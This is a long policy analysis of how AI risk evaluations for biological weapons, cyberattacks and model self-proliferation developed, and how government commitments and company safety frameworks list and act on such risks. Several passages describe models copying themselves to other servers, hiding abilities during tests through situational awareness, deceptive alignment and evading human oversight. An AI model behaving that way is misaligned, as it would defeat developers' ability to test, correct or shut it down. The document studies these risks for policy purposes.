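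The findings on disinformation were in some ways more worrying. Red-teamers judged that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially when paired with a human editor. If researchers and officials had chosen risks by how capable models already were, propaganda would have ranked well above self-proliferation.

### Why these risks suited testing

A test needs a task with a recognisable outcome. In cyber and autonomy tests, evaluators can check whether a model breaks into a practice computer or gets a copy of itself running on another server. Biology is less clear-cut, but specialists can judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, and a model's scores can be compared with the specialists' own.

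Political harm is harder to measure. Researchers can test in experiments whether a model's message changes people's opinions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, studies this, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes an increase in models' persuasive abilities. But the effect on an election also depends on who sees the message, what else they read and what rival campaigns are doing. Structural harms, such as large job losses, depend on how millions of people and companies use many different models, and Shevlane and colleagues left them out of their proposal.

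These risks were also easier to single out because governments already agreed that certain outcomes were bad. For its weapons tests, OpenAI adopted NATO's definition of proliferation, which refers to the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Export controls already covered some of the materials and equipment. Computer security already had its own professionals and tests, including the hacking competitions from which Cybench took its exercises. A government that wanted to test for harmful political influence would first have had to say which kinds were harmful, and governments with different political systems would be unlikely to agree.

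Self-proliferation fits this explanation least well. It had some precedent, since OpenAI traced the idea of self-replication back at least to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers in 1988. But mainly AI safety researchers worried about a model that earns money and keeps itself running. ARC turned that concern into a series of ordinary computer tasks that anyone could watch a model attempt.

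Some harms are easier to test for than others, though these are not necessarily the most likely ones. A company could promise to test whether its models would help with biological weapons and have some idea of what to do next, but a promise to test for damage to public debate would have been much harder to carry out.

### Biology

A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so a small group that released one could in principle kill far more people than with a conventional weapon. Making a pathogen takes scientific knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill. Most people with all of these have spent years in legitimate laboratories, and very few of them want to cause a pandemic. The fear is that a model could replace part of that training and so increase the number of people able to make an attempt.

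When seven companies made their commitments to the White House in July 2023, the public evidence on chatbots and biology consisted mainly of the GPT-4 tests and a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice and colleagues, 2023). Five days later, Anthropic published *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (2023), about its work with biosecurity experts. Two controlled comparisons followed in January 2024, a few months before the Seoul summit, one by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at RAND, an American policy research institute, and the other by Patwardhan and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI. All four studies used models that are long out of date.

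| Study | Participants | What they did | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | Students without scientific training, in one MIT course | Spent an hour asking chatbots for help with causing a pandemic | None | The chatbots named candidate pathogens and gave general guidance |
| Anthropic, July 2023 | Biosecurity experts, for more than 150 hours | Probed the company's models for harmful biological knowledge | None | The models sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level, but not often in most areas |
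| Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024 | 12 main teams of three | Planned a fictional attack over seven weeks | Teams with the internet only | No statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, January 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | People with the internet only | Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; neither difference was statistically significant |

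This was weak evidence that chatbots made an attack easier. Neither of the 2023 studies could show what a chatbot added, because a patient person with a search engine might have found the same information. The two studies with a comparison group found no clear benefit, but they were too small to rule out a modest one, since OpenAI's had only 25 people in each group. None of these studies involved laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) observe that the published studies with human participants had mostly tested planning and finding information. The few that involved hands-on laboratory work were very small or short.

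A company needs much less evidence to justify testing a model than to justify withholding it. Sceptics could fairly conclude that the models of 2023 had not been shown to help anyone build a biological weapon, but this was only a limited objection to testing. The people calling for tests were also worried mostly about later models. Anthropic wrote in July 2023 that, without measures against them, the risks could become real within two to three years.

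The evidence from that period is much better, but it is mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which biology novices worked on difficult problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some tasks. Ten participants had no scientific background, and 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. With access to several AI models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had scores on four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with AI beat them on three of those four.

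The models alone often did even better, so the novices were not using them to their full ability. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, even in the experts' own specialities. Their own study has weaknesses, including that participants knew whether they had AI and that some had experience testing language models. These probably don't explain the whole effect, given its size.

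The laboratory result was quite different. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no human guidance. On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

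With so few successes in either group, that comparison could have missed a real benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold improvement. Hong and colleagues concluded that AI models from mid-2025 gave novices a modest benefit but did not substantially increase their chance of finishing.

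Many readers took this as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only from practice. A team from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, offered a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026). They reexamined one task in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting work at the bench. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 finished the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method, which puts the success rate at 41% (12 of 29).

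The models had often given bad advice on this step, which requires no manual skill. Newer models avoid several of these mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues think a trial using them could find more uplift. They base this prediction on the quality of the models' advice, and confirming it would take another laboratory trial with people.

AISI's findings give more support to the idea that models help. Novices who used AI to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with people using only the internet. AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It has not published enough detail to show how much of this was due to the model, and keener participants may have been more likely both to use it and to succeed.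 In Hong and colleagues' trial, heavier use did not significantly predict success on the one task where they could check this.

Scientists still disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so nobody should rely on inexperience as a defence. They write for SecureBio, whose staff also took part in Zhang and colleagues' study and in the reanalysis of the trial. Several of the more worrying findings therefore come from a fairly small group of people, though this doesn't make them wrong. Stephen Turner, a data scientist who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, reviewed AI biosecurity tests in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). Turner describes the review's main subject as the gap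 between what the tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

Developers now take seriously the risk that models could help people who are not novices. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports the model's tests, Anthropic treated the model as capable of helping with known types of chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, for new types of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described the OpenAI model, released in November 2026, as highly capable in biology but without a distinct jump over earlier models.

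The tests have moved in the same direction. In 2023, studies mainly tested whether a chatbot could tell people things they could not easily look up. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI has begun to test whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. An outside company tests how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone.

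The early sceptics were therefore right about the models of their time, and right that success at a computer does not translate directly into success in the laboratory. Their case would be much harder to make about the models of 2026. Vague answers and factual errors, two of GPT-4's limitations, have become less of an obstacle, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about what people can do with good advice.

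### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack can cause enormous damage because many organisations run the same software, so someone who finds a serious flaw in a popular program can attack all of its users until they install a fix. Skilled people are scarce, but a model that does their work could run in many copies at once, against many targets. The likely harm is more financial loss and disrupted services than deaths, though an attack on hospitals or power supplies could also kill people. Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first, so a high score is harder to interpret than it is for weapons.

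The evidence for cyber risk was also weak in 2023. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was poor at building attacks, and AISI found that the best models at the end of that year completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level tasks, which suit a person with less than a year of experience. By 2025 the best models completed about half. That year AISI also tested the first model to complete any of its expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience. The length of cyber task that a model could complete half the time, measured by how long an expert would need, grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

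Short tasks differ from a real attack, which involves many steps that depend on one another. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, networks of computers that imitate a target. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could increasingly complete the easiest of the first three stages of one range but rarely the next two. A few months later, models were completing whole ranges. In tests AISI reported in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten.

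These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so a company with a competent security team would be a harder target. But AISI has found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete is doubling faster than it used to, and later models have continued the trend. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Of the three risks, the case for early testing looks strongest in hindsight for cyber risk, because a result that was close to harmless in 2023 had become a serious security concern within about three years.

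### Autonomy

Self-proliferation, in which a model copies itself to other computers, matters because it could prevent developers from turning off a model that behaves badly. If copies could pay for their own computing power and move between servers, the developer might no longer be able to find them all. Copying alone harms no one, so large harm would also require the model to do something dangerous, either because it was misaligned or because someone had given it a harmful goal. This path to harm is longer and more speculative than the paths for biological and cyber risks.

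ARC's evaluations team, which later became the independent organisation METR, followed its work on GPT-4 with a public report in the summer of 2023. The report introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability to acquire resources, create copies and adapt to new challenges in the wild. The team described the work as a pilot study, and the systems it tested completed only the easiest tasks. The evidence had hardly changed by the Seoul summit in May 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4o the week before, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that the model completed some individual steps but scored 0% on OpenAI's replication tasks over 100 trials.

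The scores have since risen sharply. AISI tests models on simplified tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of these tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models from the summer of 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The 2025 models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep their access. To succeed in real conditions, a model would have to do all of this in sequence without anyone noticing, which AISI thought unlikely.

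METR now measures autonomy more generally, by the length of task that a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were still improving rapidly in November 2026, but their abilities were getting harder to measure. METR's update to its time horizon plot added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

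The individual figures are imprecise. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66. METR had too few very long tasks at the time to be more exact. The tasks also cover a limited range of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, and someone who already knew the project would be faster.

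Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. In the November 2026 update, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations from METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that at an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons on real work. The exact ratios deserve some caution because the comparison relies on estimates derived from another index of model ability rather than METR's own measurements of those models. The general point that real work is messier than test tasks is hard to dispute.

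Models' weakness at tasks that require judgement is less reassuring for self-proliferation than for work such as scientific research. Renting a server, moving files and checking that a program runs all have a clear outcome, and models have improved most at tasks of that kind. Staying hidden from people looking for the model's copies would require more judgement.

A high score also does not show whether a model would try to copy itself without instructions. AISI had found no evidence of such attempts by the end of 2025. In 2026, however, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It said incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain about how its models behave.

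## Which risks do the White House, UK and Seoul texts name?

Weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models recur in the official texts of 2023 and 2024, but none covers all nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test for. The UK government's menu of practices includes five, and the White House commitments include three. The commitments that companies made in Seoul include none, because they refer only to "severe risks".

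In the table below, "named" means that a text mentions the capability or a close equivalent. "Partly" means that it mentions only one use of the capability, or a related or broader subject. The table leaves out the chair's statement from Bletchley, which is mainly about who should test models.

| Capability in the 2023 proposal | White House commitments | *Emerging processes* (UK) | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul commitments by companies | Seoul statement by ministers |
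|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Deception | Absent | Named | Partly (deceptive content) | Absent | Partly (to evade oversight) |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Absent | Named | Partly (disinformation) | Absent | Partly (to evade oversight) |
| Political strategy | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Weapons acquisition | Named | Named | Partly (biotechnology) | Absent | Named |
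| Long-horizon planning | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly ("agentic capabilities") |
| AI development | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Situational awareness | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Self-proliferation | Named | Named | Partly ("issues of control") | Absent | Named |

### The lists of 2023

In the White House commitments, companies promised to give "significant attention" to five subjects when red-teaming their models. One is how a model might make it easier to develop, design, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Nuclear weapons are not listed, and no reason is given. Another is cyber capabilities, with the caveat that these can also help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system".

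The companies also promised to look at self-replication, at societal risks such as bias, and at "system interaction and tool use", including a model's capacity to control physical systems. Tool use has no counterpart among the nine capabilities, because Shevlane and colleagues left out skills that are useful for almost everything. But they had much the same concern and recommended testing models both with and without external tools, since a model that can only write text may become more dangerous when someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

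The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* added deception and manipulation, such as lying effectively and convincing people to take costly actions. It listed loss of control separately, as "controllability issues", a heading that covers both propensities and one capability, autonomous replication. A company following the document could test whether a model can copy itself when told to, or whether it tries to do so without being told. The White House text refers only to a model's capacity to copy itself. The ministers in Seoul later covered both with the phrase "capability or propensity".

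None of these lists includes the other behaviours that Shevlane and colleagues wanted alignment evaluations to look for, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown or colluding with other AI systems. The nearest equivalent is the ministers' concern about models that evade human oversight.

The Bletchley Declaration is much less specific. The signatory governments said they were "especially concerned" about frontier risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying risks such as disinformation. They attributed the dangers to intentional misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It is generous to count that phrase as a partial match for self-proliferation. The text published by the UK government does not contain the word "weapon", so a developer designing tests would have to guess which uses of biotechnology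 worried the signatories.

Of the five texts, only the declaration lists disinformation among the risks of frontier models. It therefore comes closest to the political part of the 2023 definition of extreme risk, which included a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse.

### The split at Seoul

In Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks and to red-team their models for "severe and novel threats". The text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments also condenses all eight White House commitments into a single paragraph, but leaves out the specific risks to be red-teamed. The White House version committed companies to red-teaming for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security, with biological and cyber risks as examples.

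All seven companies that first made the White House commitments also signed in Seoul. They had intended to keep their earlier promises until regulations replaced them, so the White House list of risks still applied to them. Companies that signed only in Seoul promised to deal with severe risks but did not agree on what any of those risks were.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the subjects open. The signatories acknowledged that the science was still evolving, and a fixed list might have gone out of date or encouraged companies to ignore anything not on it. Companies also had to fill the gap themselves, because they promised to set thresholds and give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk. But a company can choose subjects that suit it, and later drop one, without breaking its promise. It is also harder for outsiders to compare companies that choose different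 subjects.

The ministers, who met the following day, were more specific. In their AI Seoul Summit statement, they said severe risks could come from a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Severe risks could also come from a model that evades human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without human permission.

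The ministers did not list cyberattacks or use the word "cyber" anywhere in their statement, although the White House, the UK menu and the Bletchley Declaration had all included them. They gave no reason. It may have been easier to agree on chemical and biological weapons because international treaties already ban them, and the statement cites two of those treaties in the same paragraph. Hacking tools have no comparable ban, and defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. The omission is not evidence that the ministers thought cyber risks were minor, since they wrote only that severe risks "could" come from the dangers they listed, and they planned to define more of the relevant capabilities before the next summit, in France.

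The ministers' statement also uses deception and manipulation in a narrower sense. Shevlane and colleagues considered a persuasive model dangerous partly because a person could use it to spread a narrative or talk people into unethical acts. The ministers mentioned manipulation only as a way for a model to escape oversight, so their list would not cover an obedient model that was very good at producing propaganda for its user.

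### What dropped out

Political strategy, AI development and situational awareness are missing from all five texts. The closest any text comes to long-horizon planning is the ministers' remark that researchers should gather more data on models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning models that can pursue goals through their own actions.

None of the texts explains these omissions. The four capabilities could make many different harms easier to cause or more severe, whereas weapons and cyberattacks are recognisable harms in themselves. The four also overlap with what customers want. For example, Shevlane and colleagues suggested a high score in forecasting competitions about world affairs as one sign of political strategy, but that score would also be a selling point for a model meant to help diplomats or investors.

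That is a good reason not to treat any of the four as dangerous by itself, but a weaker reason not to test for them, because the main concern in the 2023 proposal was combinations of capabilities. Most of the official texts list each danger separately. The UK's menu suggests considering the risks of combining a model with other models or tools, but not those of combining several capabilities in one model.

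The most serious omission is probably situational awareness, which could let a model hide its abilities during a test. Leaving it off a list therefore reduces confidence in the tests for all the remaining risks. AI development also affects every other risk, because a model that speeds up AI research could make them all arrive sooner.

### Bias and other societal harms

The official texts also include harms that the 2023 proposal had set aside. The companies that made the White House commitments promised to test for societal risks such as bias and discrimination, discuss them in public reports, and prioritize research on them. The UK government recommended evaluating models for societal harms, such as content that reinforces harmful stereotypes. At Bletchley, governments affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing fairness, privacy and bias, and then turned to the "particular safety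 risks" of frontier models.

Shevlane and colleagues had not dismissed bias, which existing evaluations already measured. They cited fairness research as a model for their own field, because early findings of gender and racial bias had led to new areas of study. Their proposal did, however, leave out structural risks.

There are good arguments for covering both bias and extreme risks in one set of commitments. Bias was already affecting people in 2023, while the extreme risks were mostly forecasts. Tests for bias also existed, so companies could start on that part at once. And a list limited to catastrophes would have supported critics who feared that politicians would neglect present harms.

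The main argument against mixing these risks is that the test results call for different responses. A developer may need to withhold a model that could help someone start a pandemic. If a model gives worse answers about some groups of people than others, the developer will usually try to correct the problem, warn users or restrict particular uses. A bias that hardly matters in a coding assistant could be serious in software that screens job applicants. The UK government acknowledged that bias is difficult to define and open to different interpretations, and separately recommended that organisations test models for the contexts in which they deploy them.

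A mixed list can also hide neglect. The White House text lists five subjects for significant attention without ranking them, and a company could test thoroughly for bias, do very little on weapons, and still publish an impressive account of its red-teaming. The UK's approach seems better because it covers the same subjects but puts dangerous capabilities, controllability and societal harms under separate headings, which makes a missing test easier to notice.

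Societal harms were much less prominent by the time of the Seoul summit. The companies promised to prioritise research on "societal risks", but they no longer mentioned bias or promised to discuss societal risks in their public reports.

### What companies put in their frameworks

Companies had to decide for themselves which severe risks their safety frameworks would cover. The counts below come from METR's comparison, last updated in December 2025, which lists the subjects in each of the twelve frameworks published by then.

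| Subject | Frameworks, out of 12 | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | All except Naver; Cohere's covers malware |
| AI research carried out by AI | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI |
| Misalignment or loss of control | 3 | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |
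| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, Nvidia |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, Nvidia |
| Self-replication | 1 | Magic |

The companies made nearly the same choices on biological weapons and cyberattacks, although they had no common list to follow. On other risks, their choices differ a good deal from those of governments. The White House, UK and ministerial texts all name self-replication, but only Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, made it a full subject of its framework. Six companies included AI development, which none of the official texts name.

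The frameworks also differ in ways their headings don't show. Naver and xAI both cover "loss of control", but xAI's example tests for it measure whether a model lies under pressure and whether it flatters users. Neither test would show whether a model could copy itself to another server. Meta has no heading for persuasion, but one catastrophic outcome under its cyber heading is large-scale automated fraud, including scams that build a victim's trust over a long period. Anthropic's framework at the time set no threshold for cyber operations and mentioned them only as a capability that needed more investigation.

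None of the twelve frameworks has long-horizon planning as a main subject, but Microsoft's comes close. One of its danger levels for "advanced autonomy" describes a model that can complete a range of general tasks worth several days of human work and recover from complex errors.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had the most unusual interpretation of the Seoul promise. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. None of these serious harms is obviously what the ministers meant by a severe risk. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular areas of use and do not focus only on catastrophes. The Seoul commitments do not rule out this approach.

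Companies also had to decide how much harm makes a risk severe. OpenAI set the level at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term "catastrophic risk" and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly count under OpenAI's definition but might not under Anthropic's.

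### How the lists changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm;
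- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition;
- people could not already cause it with the tools available in about 2021;
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address persuasion by other means, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. Persuasion probably failed the criteria because OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers only deaths, injuries and economic damage, whereas the 2023 proposal had also included political disruption. Someone who used a model to manipulate an election might cause no deaths or measurable economic damage.

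*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called the decision to stop tracking persuasion the one big change its author was "definitely not okay with". The essay accepts that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that OpenAI still has its own responsibility. It adds that persuasion did not even become a "research category", the new lower tier for capabilities that OpenAI studies without formally tracking. This second point is harder to answer, because OpenAI created that tier for capabilities that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Failing the criteria therefore does not explain why persuasion was left out of it.

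Three other subjects did move to the lower tier: nuclear and radiological weapons, self-replication, and long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI's reason for moving nuclear and radiological weapons was that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The other two subjects had been part of model autonomy. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new framework, and that some praised its stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication. The framework describes that threat separately, but OpenAI no longer treated it as one of its main categories.

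Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a persuasion risk to its framework. The first version, published four days before the Seoul commitments, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). The second added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September 2025 the company added "harmful manipulation", meaning the misuse of a model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for this, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

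These studies suggest that the capability can be measured, at least in part, but they do not show how much harm it would cause outside an experiment. Google DeepMind's definition requires that the manipulation could reasonably lead to harm on a severe scale, but unlike OpenAI's, it does not limit that harm to deaths and financial losses. The two companies could therefore agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether a safety framework should cover that capability.

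In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept manipulation as a risk and added a level for "stealth and situational awareness". No official list had included situational awareness. The level is one of the framework's new "tracked capability levels", which cover risks that are significant but may appear before a model reaches the company's thresholds for severe harm. The same update combined misalignment and machine-learning research into one area, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis. Google DeepMind reasons that automated research could reduce society's ability to manage several kinds of AI risk.

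Other companies also gave more prominence to AI research done by AI. OpenAI made it a separate category in 2025. The category's lower threshold is a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's 2026 policy extends the subject to any field, such as energy, robotics or weapons development, in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. The threshold is either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

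Anthropic also dropped its thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons, which the 2025 version had included. The version in force from July 2026 has thresholds for known and new types of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research. It still has none for cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills and considers its recent models the strongest at hacking that it has released. Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover the dangers that have thresholds, and the company may add others.

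## Do the commitments say what must happen when an evaluation finds danger?

Of the promises companies made between 2023 and 2026, only the Seoul commitments include a pledge to hold back a model that is too dangerous, but each company sets its own risk limit and judges for itself whether its safeguards keep the risk below that limit. The other promises cover testing, reporting or internal controls, and don't say what a company must do after a bad result. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* explains much more fully how results should affect decisions, but nobody has to follow it.

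Five questions are useful for comparing the texts:

1. Must the developer evaluate its model?
2. At which stage?
3. What result counts as too dangerous?
4. What must the developer then do?
5. Who checks?

Only governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, and neither places duties on developers.

### Tests without a stated consequence

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House internal and external red-teaming "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The scope covered only models beyond the existing frontier, so the promise did not require a company that had just caught up with GPT-4 to test its model, even if its safeguards were much weaker than OpenAI's. The promise also did not cover models still in training or used only internally.

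The companies promised to publish a report on their safety evaluations for each significant release within scope, including tests of the model's "fitness for deployment". They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The commitments set no standard for fitness and did not require companies to withhold a model that was unfit.

A company could fulfil the duty in the introduction to the commitments and still release a dangerous model, although the introduction sounds stricter. It says companies must establish that a product is safe before the public can use it, which, taken literally, would rule out releasing an unsafe model. But the next sentence explains that this means testing the systems, letting outsiders test them, assessing the risks and publishing the results.

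Publication puts some pressure on a company, since few would want to report that they had found a serious danger and gone ahead anyway. But the duty to report applies only to models the company releases, so the public would learn of the danger when the model was already in use, and would learn nothing about models the company kept for itself.

The companies also promised to draw on independent experts for red-teaming, but they could choose the experts. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, pointed out that the commitments lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023), the version for a second round of companies, adds that risk management is "specific to the capabilities of each AI system". That is reasonable, but without thresholds it mostly gives companies more discretion.

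In the chair's statement on safety testing, which the UK government published after the Bletchley meeting, participants acknowledged that new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed", including through tests for harmful capabilities. Developers were responsible for the tests and for the technical means of reducing risks. The statement does not specify what result would be too dangerous or what decisions should depend on such a result.

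The statement's main addition was a role for governments. They recognised their "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries, and they planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where the developer would deploy the model. The UK said its new AI Safety Institute would have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models. Under these plans, more officials would hear about a bad result, and some might already have legal powers they could use, but the statement gave them no new power to delay a release.

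### The UK's menu

Six of the nine processes in the UK government's *Emerging processes* correspond to promises that companies had made to the White House three months earlier. The process that links test results to decisions is not one of the six. The government called it "responsible capability scaling", and it works roughly as follows:

1. Before developing or deploying a model, the company sets risk thresholds. It ties them to specific, testable observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model has crossed one.
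2. For each threshold, the company commits in advance to take certain steps in development or deployment only if particular mitigations are in place.
3. If a model reaches a threshold, the company tells the government and proposes mitigations. After applying them, it assesses the remaining risk and informs the government again before deployment.
4. If the agreed mitigations are not in place, the company is ready to pause training or reduce access to the model. It has warned customers that this could happen and has made plans to limit the disruption.

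The government also suggested setting lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a company would start to act before its model reached the most worrying level. It suggested that the company's board might approve the whole policy and that named individuals might be accountable for important decisions. Outside evaluators would get enough time, permission to fine-tune the model, and access to a version without its safeguards.

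The UK government's document is in some ways closer to a decision rule than the original proposal. Shevlane and colleagues expected thresholds to exist one day, while the UK government recommended that companies set them in advance and attach a response to each. Like the proposal, the document covers training and internal use as well as public release. It also tells companies to "ensure processes are in place to respond to evaluation results", but then explains more tentatively that, depending on the results, a company "would probably" need to adopt further safety measures.

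The document's weakness is that the government let companies decide which practices applied to them, so a company could adopt none of them without breaking a promise.

### Seoul's pledge not to deploy

The commitments that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced in May 2024 are structured much like the UK's menu, but companies signed these. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to assess whether a model had breached them or come close. They also promised to explain how they would keep risks within the thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one.

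The most important clause requires companies to have processes for dangerous findings that let them continue developing and deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risks are those that remain after mitigation. If mitigations cannot keep the risk low enough, then "in the extreme" the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". No other company promise in this comparison is comparable, and keeping this one could mean abandoning an entire product.

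The commitments also apply to more models than the White House ones did, because they cover a company that only catches up with its rivals.

Several qualifications weaken the pledge. Companies must assess risk, but they need only consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". They separately promised to red-team their models for severe threats, so they can't skip testing altogether. They can still decide that a particular result, or an outside evaluator's findings, should not count for much.

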